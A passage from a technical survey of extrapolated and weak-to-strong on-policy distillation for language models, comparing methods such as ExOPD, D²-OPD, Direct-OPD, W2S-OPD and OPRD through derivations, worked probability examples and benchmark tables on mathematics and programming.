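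In the running example, $\lambda=2$ gives A a weight of $0.6^2/0.3=1.2$, B a weight of $0.3^2/0.4=0.225$ and C a weight of $0.1^2/0.3=0.033$. Dividing by their sum gives the last row of this table:

| Weight $\lambda$ | A (correct) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (anchor) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 (target) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The score rises from 0.60 to 0.82, although the calculation doesn't use correctness. A gains because the target gives it twice as much probability as the anchor does.

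Training could also have made the teacher worse on a second question, where A is again correct. Here the anchor gives the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. At $\lambda=2$ the probabilities become 0.27, 0.69 and 0.04, so the score falls from 0.40 to 0.27. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, the average would still rise from 0.50 to 0.54.

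A short calculation gives the condition for a gain. Let $p$ be the target's accuracy on a question, and let $\bar s_{\text{correct}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average values of $\log(\pi_{\text{target}}/\pi_{\text{anchor}})$ over the target's correct and wrong answers. Differentiating the expected score at the target gives

$$\left.\frac{dJ(\pi_\lambda)}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=1}=p(1-p)\,\big(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

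A small step past the target therefore helps if training raised the probability of correct answers more than that of wrong ones. The slope is 0.28 on the first question and −0.13 on the second. A teacher trained with rewards for correct answers should have a positive slope on most questions, but not all.

### An amplified mistake

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested extrapolation on a real model trained to make a mistake. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter teacher to end lists one item early in about 19% of its answers when asked for eight items. The student was a smaller model that already did this 1.3% of the time.

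Plain distillation raised the student's error rate by 19.8 points, to about the teacher's level. With $\lambda=1.4$ the rate rose by 48.1 points, so the student made the mistake more than twice as often as its teacher. This is close to the formula's prediction. If the only two options are closing early and continuing, $\pi_\lambda$ gives the error a probability of about 0.44.

Students that initially almost never closed the list early mostly did not learn to do so within 42 training steps at either weight. Reverse KL hardly changes the probability of a token that the student almost never produces, as Tang and Yang's experiments on new facts also showed. The extrapolated target gave closing early most of the probability, so the students that avoided this error did so because they learned slowly.

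### Students and teachers of the same size

Yang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, in its non-thinking mode, on mathematics and another on programming, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They then distilled each of these teachers back into the original model, which also served as the anchor. They tested mathematics on four sets of competition problems and programming on three benchmarks. They first trained the mathematics teacher for 500 steps and the programming teacher for 300, then repeated the experiment with teachers trained for 1,200 steps.

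*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison with the same kind of teachers. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The two papers' programming averages can't be compared, because *REOPD* weights each benchmark by its number of tasks.

| Experiment | Student before | Teacher | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, mathematics | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
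| Yang, programming | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Yang, mathematics, longer-trained teacher | 15.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Yang, programming, longer-trained teacher | 52.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| Sun, mathematics | 17.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| Sun, programming | 56.8 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.7 |

Plain distillation scored within a point of the teacher in every row, as the argument for the cap predicts. Extrapolation beat the teacher by 0.3 to 2.0 points in five of the six rows, but scored below both the teacher and plain distillation in the sixth.

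These margins are small. The mathematics tests contain 120 problems, so a two-point lead is two to three problems, and more than half of Yang and colleagues' largest lead comes from AIME 2024. Each average rests on 3,840 sampled answers, so chance in sampling could shift the difference between two models by up to about a point. Yang and colleagues also picked 1.25 after comparing several weights on these same benchmarks, which favours their first results. They kept that weight fixed in later experiments, including one in which a single student learned from both teachers and beat each in its own field, scoring 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in programming.

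The student might have beaten its teacher only because the teacher's training stopped too early. To check, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 46.9, still below the 48.0 that the student reached after 50 steps of extrapolated distillation. But the teacher trained for 1,200 steps reached 51.9, and extrapolation added only 0.3 points to that. So the first gain looks more like a shortcut to improvements that further reinforcement learning would also have produced than like an ability it could not have produced.

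A third group, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), got much worse results in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*. They tested four pairs of models, each an open model and a copy trained further by reinforcement learning, with three training runs per method. At $\lambda=1.25$ the student finished below its teacher in every pair, by 5 to 17 points. In three pairs it also finished below its own score before distillation, though in one of these by less than a tenth of a point.

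In those three pairs, plain distillation also left the student worse than it started, so something in the set-up harmed the students under both methods. In one pair, the extrapolated student did better than the plainly distilled one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that on-policy distillation can fail than that extrapolation causes the failure.

### Noise, length and higher weights

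Li, Chen and colleagues trace part of the damage to the way training estimates the reward. In the per-token form given in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, a sampled token earns

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}}{\pi}+(\lambda-1)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}}.$$

The first term shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher. The second compares two frozen models, so it keeps varying from token to token however close the student gets, and its variance grows with $(\lambda-1)^2$. In one of their pairs, the variance of the whole reward was 12.6 times as high at $\lambda=2$ as at $\lambda=1$. This noise would do the most harm when the teacher differs little from the anchor, because the second term then carries little useful signal. The largest loss did occur in such a pair.

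In Yang and colleagues' experiments, raising $\lambda$ from 1.25 to 1.5 made training less stable and could lower accuracy. They suggest that the student learned to favor tokens with extreme log-ratios whether or not those tokens were useful, much as policies exploit errors in a learned reward when training goes too far. Sun and colleagues found that the best weight also depends on the task. It was 1.25 in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, where the student scored 63.6 and its teacher 63.5.

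Sun and colleagues' own method reduces the extra push on tokens where student and teacher disagree strongly. It scored 47.7 in mathematics and 63.4 in programming without a weight chosen separately for each subject. When they removed this token-by-token control, the mathematics score dropped to 43.4.

Answers also grow longer as $\lambda$ rises, which Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to a bias toward length in the log-ratio reward. This makes it harder to compare values of $\lambda$, because benchmarks cut off answers at a fixed limit and mark the unfinished ones wrong. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter mathematics teacher into 1.7-billion-parameter students and scored the same students under two limits. The table shows how much the limit can affect average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025.

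| Weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy, limit of 16,000 tokens | Answers cut off | Accuracy, limit of 32,000 tokens | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 39.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 36.7% | 53.1% | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 34.6% | 62.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% |
| 2.0 | 32.1% | 71.1% | 45.4% | 3.9% |

Extrapolation lowers accuracy under the shorter limit and raises it under the longer one. Yang and colleagues used a limit of about 16,000 tokens, so unfinished answers may explain part of the decline they saw at 1.5. Even under the longer limit, though, this student scored below the 56.6% its teacher averaged under the shorter one.

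### When the teacher is larger

In Yang and colleagues' tests with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, extrapolation clearly improved on plain distillation, but both students stayed well below the teacher's average of 59.7. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 23.1 with plain distillation and 25.4 with extrapolation, and the 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6 and 45.3.

That second student was the same model that reached 48.0 with a teacher of its own size, even though the smaller teacher scored almost 14 points lower than the large one. A student that cannot reproduce its teacher also cannot reproduce a target beyond it. In this setting, extrapolation probably helps by pushing the student harder in a useful direction, and the exact position of the optimum matters little.

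When the teacher is larger than the student, developers must also choose which model to use as the anchor. The log-ratio between a large teacher and a small untrained student reflects both what the teacher learned in its last round of training and every other difference between the two models, such as style and general knowledge. Using the teacher's earlier version as the anchor removes those other differences. This improved results in both mathematics and programming when Yang and colleagues tested it with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. It requires access to the earlier version, which developers often do not publish, and enough computing power to run that version on every answer.

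### Separating direction from distance

With a fixed $\lambda$, the distance from the teacher to the new optimum depends on how large the log-ratio is at each point in the text. Suppose the teacher gives some token a probability of one in a million, the anchor gives it one in a trillion, and the two models otherwise match. Both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio is a million, so at $\lambda=2$ the new target gives the token a probability of one half. An error of this kind is hard to detect in an average, because the token's squared log-ratio is only 0.0002 when weighted by how often the teacher produces it.

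Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, choose the direction first and then limit the distance. At each position, the target for the next token $a$ is

$$\tilde q(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{target}}(a)\,e^{\beta d(a)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{target}})\le\varepsilon,$$

where $d(a)$ is the direction and $\beta$ the strength of the push. If $d$ is the log-ratio between teacher and anchor, then $\beta=\lambda-1$ gives ExOPD's target for that token. D²-OPD starts from $\beta=19$, which corresponds to a weight of 20, and lowers it until the divergence is within the limit $\varepsilon$, usually 1. In the first of their three experiments, the limit was active at more than 60% of positions early in training.

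The limit also restricts rare tokens. Let $\rho$ be the total probability that the teacher gives to some set of tokens, and $w$ the probability that the new target gives to the same set. Treating the set as one outcome and everything else as another can only lower the divergence, so

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;w\log\frac{w}{\rho}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\rho}\;\ge\;w\log\frac1\rho-\log2.$$

The last step holds because the entropy of a choice between two outcomes is at most $\log 2$. Rearranging gives

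$$w\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\log2}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, a token that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance can get a probability of at most 0.12, compared with 0.5 under the fixed weight. For a token with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the bound is 0.25. The bound does not protect against mistakes that the teacher makes often, since the new target may put all its probability on any token that the teacher gives a probability of at least 0.37.

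D²-OPD sets the direction by combining two log-ratios, one between the teacher and its earlier version and one between the teacher and the untrained student. The log-ratio that varies less across tokens gets more weight. For example, if its standard deviation is half the other's, it gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. The student then learns the new target with forward KL.

Fang and colleagues distilled three larger Qwen3 models into smaller ones that had only been pretrained. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three sets of competition problems. No earlier version of the 30-billion-parameter teacher was available, so that row uses only the student before distillation as the anchor.

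| Teacher and student | Student before | Plain distillation | ExOPD | D²-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 19.6 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 77.8 |
| 4B to 1.7B | 4.8 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| 30B to 8B | 27.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 78.4 |

D²-OPD had the highest average of the distillation methods compared, without the very long answers that ExOPD often produced. It still closed only 37% to 59% of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher. These experiments are evidence that extrapolation makes a better training signal, but they don't show whether a student can pass its target.

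The ablations, in which Fang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time for the first pair, separate the contributions:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.2 |
| Untrained student as the only anchor | 45.1 |
| Reverse KL in place of forward KL | 44.4 |
| Teacher's earlier version as the only anchor | 44.3 |
| No limit on the divergence | 43.3 |
| No extrapolation | 34.2 |

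Extrapolation accounts for most of the improvement, and the limit adds about four points. Fang and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Plain distillation and ExOPD at $\lambda=1$ have the same objective, for instance, but scored 27.6 and 26.1. The best limit varies. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy rose from 43.2 at $\varepsilon=1$ to 48.5 at $\varepsilon=16$, the loosest limit they tried for that pair.

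### Extrapolating the parameters

A related method needs no further training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, take a model's parameters before and after a round of training on human preferences and continue along the line between them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}}).$$

This method is called ExPO. To a first approximation, it improves the model if quality was still rising in that direction when training stopped. The value of $\alpha$, at most 0.5, was chosen by scoring the answers with a separate reward model, so the method uses some outside information about quality.

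Zheng and colleagues found that ExPO raised the scores of all twelve open models they tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. In another test, a model trained on only 20% of the preference data won 21.3% of comparisons after extrapolation, while the model trained on all the data won 17.3% without it. These win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. One 20-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points without this correction but only 2.4 with it. The researchers warn that extrapolation amplifies learned habits such as wordiness along with real improvements.

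Yang and colleagues applied ExPO to their teachers, which then scored 45.8 in mathematics and 61.0 in programming, almost the same as before. When they averaged the two teachers' parameters and extrapolated from the result, the new model scored 62.6 in programming, better than ExOPD's 62.0, but only 45.0 in mathematics. Moving further in that direction could therefore still improve the programming teacher's parameters somewhat, but apparently not the mathematics teacher's.

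### What the anchor adds

Comparing the target with an anchor shows which answers are becoming more probable, which the target alone can't show. If the anchor gave every answer the same probability, it would cancel out of the formula for $\pi_\lambda$, and the new target would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{target}}^{\lambda}$, which is the target sampled at a temperature of $1/\lambda$. Extrapolation would then have the same effect as lowering the temperature, and could correct an error only where the right answer was already the most probable.

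An informative anchor removes that restriction. Suppose training raised the probability of the correct answer, A, from 0.1 to 0.3, lowered B from 0.8 to 0.6, and left C at 0.1. At a low temperature, the target always answers B and scores zero. At $\lambda=2$, the probability of A rises to 0.62, because A is the only answer that training made more likely.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the information in the shift came from the correctness checks used to reward the teacher during reinforcement learning. The student never sees those checks, but the difference between the two policies reflects their effect, along with whatever else changed in the same round. If training rewarded something other than quality, the resulting shift would be just as easy to extrapolate.

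Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether the choice of anchor matters by moving the extrapolation inside the network. Their method, RIDE, compares the teacher's hidden states (the numbers a network computes at each layer) with those of its earlier version. It then trains the student's hidden states to move past the teacher's, in the direction away from the earlier version. The student scored above the teacher in all four pairs, by 0.3 to 1.1 points, though in three of them the lead was within the normal variation between training runs. For the pair with the largest lead, they repeated the experiment with other directions of the same length. Matching the teacher's hidden states without extrapolating scored 54.5. Extrapolating away from an unrelated model scored 54.8, extrapolating in a random direction scored 55.0, and extrapolating away from the teacher's earlier version scored 56.4.

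## Can a weak model's improvement be passed on to a stronger one?

Training a strong model to match a weaker one can make it worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 into a 7-billion-parameter student that already scored 56.7%. The student's score fell to about 50%, which is what the argument for the cap predicts when a student starts above its target. But reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's score from 28.5% to 51.3%, and when the student learned from the change this training made to the teacher, instead of from the finished teacher, its score rose to 63.1%.

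### The policy shift as a reward

Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, needs two versions of the weak model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. The reward for an answer is the policy shift between them:

$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is positive for answers that reinforcement learning made more probable in the weak model. The student writes its own answers, earns this reward for them, and pays a penalty for distance from its own starting point:

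$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\Delta(y\mid x)]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}).$$

This is reward maximisation with an anchor, so the closed form from the first section applies, with $\Delta$ as the reward and $\alpha$ as the price of moving away:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\Delta(y\mid x)/\alpha}=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

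The weak model enters only through the ratio. In the following example with $\alpha=1$, the student is better than the weak model even after the weak model's training:

| Answer | Weak model before | Weak model after | Ratio | Student before | Student's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

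Matching the weak model would lower the student's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.40. Applying the ratio raises it to 0.73.

If the weak model's training had reached the optimum for some reward $r$ and penalty $\beta$, the ratio would be proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and the student's optimum would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$. This is the same optimum the student would have if trained directly on $r$ with a penalty of $\alpha\beta$. Real training only approximates this. Feng and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their reinforcement-learning runs, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them. The shift can still serve as a reward, but it reflects everything that changed in training, not just accuracy.

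If the student starts as a copy of the weak model before that model's training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ and $\pi_{\text{before}}$ cancel at $\alpha=1$ and the method becomes plain distillation. A smaller $\alpha$ gives the extrapolation described in the previous section.

### Three students and one weak teacher

In practice, Direct-OPD computes the reward at each position over the student's 16 most likely tokens, and trains on only the first 2,048 tokens of each answer. Feng and colleagues applied the same shift to three students. The table gives accuracy in percent.

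| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher (1.5B), reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

Each test has 30 problems, so the gains are between one and three problems, but scores rose in all six comparisons. Two of the students started above the teacher on both tests, so copying it closely would have lowered their scores. The Qwen3 students' most likely tokens also stayed less similar to the teacher's than those of R1-Distill-7B, which comes from the same family as the teacher. Both findings are evidence against imitation as the explanation for the gains.

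A second weak pair, from a different training pipeline, raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 59.0% on AIME 2024 and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3% to 61.2%. That teacher scored 72.5%, so both students learned from a better model and neither matched it.

### Cheaper than direct reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues also compared two methods that used the same number of reinforcement-learning steps. One trained R1-Distill-7B directly. The other trained its 1.5-billion-parameter relative and transferred the resulting shift to the 7B model. Transfer scored higher on AIME 2025 for a similar amount of elapsed time when the weak model came from step 600 or later. The shift from step 300 was weaker. A run of 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model and 320 hours for the large one, while the transfer added about four hours on eight processors.

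This is good evidence that the transfer saves computation, but weaker evidence that it can perform better than direct reinforcement learning, because longer direct training might catch up. In a second comparison, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the transfer only matched direct reinforcement learning, at 63.5%.

In principle, a developer can combine several shifts. If each stage uses the result of the last one as its anchor, the ideal outcome is

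$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after},1}}{\pi_{\text{before},1}}\right)^{1/\alpha_1}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after},2}}{\pi_{\text{before},2}}\right)^{1/\alpha_2},$$

so the order of the stages doesn't matter. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the first weak pair's shift and then on the second's, and report that the second stage added to the gains of the first. The second teacher was much stronger than the student, though, so this experiment tests composition more than it tests learning from weaker models.

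### When the signal fails

The weak models evaluate the student's text, and their log-ratio means little on text that neither of them would produce. Feng and colleagues saw this when they trained on longer answers. After 40 steps, a student trained on 6,000 tokens per answer had moved further in the direction of the shift than one trained on 2,000, but it scored lower (45.6% versus 48.8%). They suggest that the log-ratio becomes large and unreliable late in a long answer.

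The penalty matters for the same reason. If $\alpha$ is too small, the student drifts into text to which both weak models assign low probability, and if it is too large, the student can't follow the shift. The best $\alpha$ differed between pairs, and a higher reward sometimes went with lower accuracy, so a developer can't choose $\alpha$ by watching the reward. Feng and colleagues adjust it automatically, raising it by 1% when the average shift on the student's text is positive and lowering it by 1% when it is negative.

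### A proxy teacher

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, turn the same contrast into a target that the student can match. Their method, W2S-OPD, takes the logits of the student's starting model at each token and adds the difference between the logits of two weaker models:

$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(z_{\text{start}}+\gamma\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})\big)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

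Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The student minimises its reverse KL to this proxy teacher on its own answers. For a single choice, the proxy teacher is exactly Direct-OPD's optimum with $\gamma=1/\alpha$. W2S-OPD is therefore ordinary distribution matching, and the cap applies to it. The student can outperform every existing model involved because the target is a new policy that may be better than all of them.

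The student was Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, and the weak pair was Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model before | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| Weak model after | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student before | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Student, plain distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student, W2S-OPD | 51.8 | 60.9 |

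The student outscored the weak teacher by three points in mathematics and scored just below it in programming. When Yu and colleagues trained one student on both subjects, using the matching weak pair for each question, it scored 52.1 in mathematics and 61.1 in programming, so learning both hurt neither skill. Of the tokens that the shift raised most, 15.7% came from planning, compared with 8.6% of tokens overall, and 40.5% came from analysing the problem, compared with 33.2% overall. Carrying out the solution accounted for 24.0% of them, compared with 40.7% overall.

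The contrast doesn't have to come from reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the pair and raised the student's mathematics score from 17.0 to 23.0, although the student was already better than both models. Almost half of that gain came from one of the four tests. They also contrasted a weak model given a correct hint with the same model given a wrong hint, which added 1.4 points. That version requires a known solution to each training question.

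### How much of the gain belongs to the weak model?

"Stronger" means different things in these two sets of experiments. Two of Feng and colleagues' students outscored the weak teacher from the start. Yu and colleagues' student was twice the size of its teacher but started 32 points behind it in mathematics, so most of its improvement was catching up.

In *Waypoint-OPD*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran Direct-OPD in the second kind of setting. Reinforcement learning had raised their 4-billion-parameter weak model's score from 24.8% to 56.1% on seven mathematics tests.

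| Student | Before | Plain distillation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

Direct-OPD beat plain distillation each time, but every student, whatever its size, finished within about two points of the weak teacher. Waypoint-OPD, Hou and colleagues' own method, also uses a checkpoint of the weak model from halfway through its training. At each position, it applies the shift only to the extent that both halves of training pushed the probabilities in the same direction. This added about two points without checking any answers during training, though Hou and colleagues selected each student's best checkpoint by its accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the seven tests.

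In a broader comparison, the student tended to gain about as much as the weak model had. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, kept Qwen3-8B as the student and varied the weak pair. The student's gain had a correlation of 0.96 with the difference in score within the pair. For example, reinforcement learning had improved one 4-billion-parameter model by 26.9 points, and its shift improved the student by 26.8.

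Wu and colleagues conclude that changes produced by training transfer well, whereas differences in size transfer weakly or not at all. The conclusion about size is less certain. In two of their pairs, the larger model was only about a point better, so there was little to transfer. A pair from different model generations, 16.6 points apart, raised the student's score by 8.2 points, not far below the 9.8 points from a reinforcement-learning pair with a similar gap. Size alone did transfer less in the closest comparison, where an 8.9-point gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B raised the student's score by 3.4 points.

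A shift that helps one student can also fail to help a student from a different model family. Shifts from Qwen3 models changed the scores of students from the older Qwen2.5 family by −2.5 to +2.7 points. When Wu and colleagues replaced the "before" model with a Qwen2.5 model, the same students gained 2.3 to 6.7 points.

### The objection that a shift is limited to what the weak model learned

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, object that a shift transfers only the improvements the weak model made. Suppose the weak model never solved a particular question in training, so its probabilities for the answers to that question didn't change. The ratio of its new to old probabilities is then 1 for every answer, and the student's optimal policy on that question is the one it started with. If the student had trained with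 a verifier instead, it could have gone from answering correctly 30% of the time to almost always.

Hou and colleagues' results fit this objection, since students of very different sizes ended near the same weak teacher. But a student can gain more than the weak model did. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the shift came from the last stage of a weak model's training. That stage had raised the weak model's score only from 44.7% to 50.1%, but the shift raised the student's from 18.4% to 43.5%. A plausible reason is that late training kept strengthening habits that the weak model already had and the student still lacked.

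### Rescaling a verifier's gradient

Park and colleagues' alternative, on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), uses the shift to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning. A verifier checks the student's answers, and GRPO turns the results into a gradient $g$ for the logits at each token, which is the direction in which the verifier's reward would move them. Let $d$ be the direction of the weak model's shift at the same token, scaled to length 1. OPRD replaces $g$ with

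$$\tilde g=g+\lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d,$$

where $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. This stretches the part of the gradient that lies along the shift and leaves the rest alone. If $g$ has a component of 0.6 along the shift and 0.8 across it, the new components are 0.9 and 0.8. If the verifier's gradient opposes the shift, with a component of −0.6, the new component is −0.9, and the student moves away from the weak model faster. OPRD phases in this second case gradually, because a beginner's correct answers still contain many bad steps.

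The verifier thus determines the direction of movement, and the weak model affects only the speed. Since $d\cdot\tilde g=(1+\lambda)(d\cdot g)$, the new gradient is zero only if the old one is, so the weak model creates no new stopping point. The proof covers the logits of a given answer but not the network's parameters, where contributions from different tokens can cancel.

The next table gives average scores over five checkpoints, so it rewards fast learning as well as a good final result.

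| Task, weak teacher and student | Weak teacher | Student before | GRPO | Plain distillation | OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B to 8B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Logic and number puzzles, 4B to 8B | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 55.2 |
| Programming, 8B to 14B | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use, 3B to 7B | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

On puzzles about who is lying, a weak teacher that was right 29% of the time helped a student surpass it and reach about 88% accuracy.

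The mathematics result probably overstates the advantage. Park and colleagues point out that Qwen3 models can already reason at length in thinking mode, so training that lengthens their answers may just bring out that ability. When they repeated the experiment with versions that had only been pretrained, OPRD's lead over the best competing method shrank from 7.9 points to 2.2. The same concern applies to the large gains that Yu, Hou and Wu and their colleagues measured, since their students also started in non-thinking mode or at similarly low scores.

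A shift can also include a harmful change. In a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, the weak model's answers had become much shorter during training. OPRD amplified this shortening, and the student stopped improving at 52.5%. It reached 89.5% when Park and colleagues measured the shift starting from a later version of the weak model, whose answers were already short.

### With and without a verifier

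Park and colleagues tested all three methods on AIME 2024 and two kinds of puzzle. Scores are again averages over checkpoints.

| Method | Verifier checks the student's answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | No | 37.8 |
| Plain distillation | No | 45.7 |
| W2S-OPD | No | 49.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 45.4 |
| OPRD | Yes | 60.8 |

The weak teacher averaged 44.0. Direct-OPD's low score is weak evidence about the information in the shift, because W2S-OPD used the same shift and scored much higher. Park and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper. Direct-OPD started with $\alpha=2.5$, which raises the weak model's ratio to the power 0.4, while W2S-OPD used a power of 1. Feng and colleagues had already found that the right strength depends on the pair of models.

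W2S-OPD's score, five points above the weak teacher's, is the better estimate of what matching can do here without a verifier. Even that result depends indirectly on a verifier, because the weak model learned from checked answers. The pairs that differ only in size avoid this dependence, and they gained at most six points. OPRD is not a matching method, so its score isn't evidence against the cap. Its 11.6-point lead over W2S-OPD shows how much the student could still learn from having its own answers checked.

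A verifier helps only if the student sometimes succeeds. When Park and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the puzzles about who is lying, most of its answers were invalid and earned the same reward, so there was almost no gradient to rescale. OPRD and GRPO both stayed below 20%, while plain distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher reached 40.5%.

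## How can a target better than any existing policy be made?

A developer can make a better target by adding information to an existing policy. The information can come from checks on the model's answers, from a search through possible moves, or from a worked solution that the model sees only during training. The model then learns to match the improved policy. The target still caps the model's performance, but the target can now be better than every existing policy.

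### Reinforcement learning as distribution matching

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already trains a policy toward such a target. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) proves that it is equivalent to matching the anchor reweighted by reward, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{anchor}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which is the closed-form optimum from the first section. A policy with a higher penalised reward (the reward minus the KL penalty) is always closer to $\pi^*$, even if the network is too small to reach it.

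In the three-answer example, with the untrained model as anchor and $\beta=0.5$, this target is right about 76% of the time. A model that always answered correctly would get a penalised reward of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the target, so this objective also caps accuracy. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises the cap to 96%. Removing the penalty is risky when the reward is incomplete. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that is rewarded only for avoiding toxic text and ends up producing a single harmless but nonsensical sentence.

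The reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 in the example. If the anchor solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, the new target solves it about seven times in 10,000. An answer with zero probability stays at zero.

### Weighting the teacher's signal by results

Checks on outcomes can also improve the signal from a teacher. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) took 512 answers written by a small student model, replaced one token in each with the token the teacher rated most likely, and let the student finish. At the position where the two models' predictions differed most, the replacement turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. A stronger teacher may choose a step that it could complete but the student can't.

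Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation (AOPD), weights each teacher token by its advantage for the student. With $h$ for the text so far and $a$ for the next token, the advantage is

$$A(h,a)=Q(h,a)-V(h),$$

where $Q$ is the student's chance of success if it writes $a$ and then continues by itself, and $V$ is its chance if it chooses the token itself. Suppose the student solves a problem 40% of the time from some point. If a clever substitution would lower this to 20% and a plain expansion would raise it to 60%, their advantages are −0.2 and +0.2. AOPD discourages the substitution, however much the teacher prefers it.

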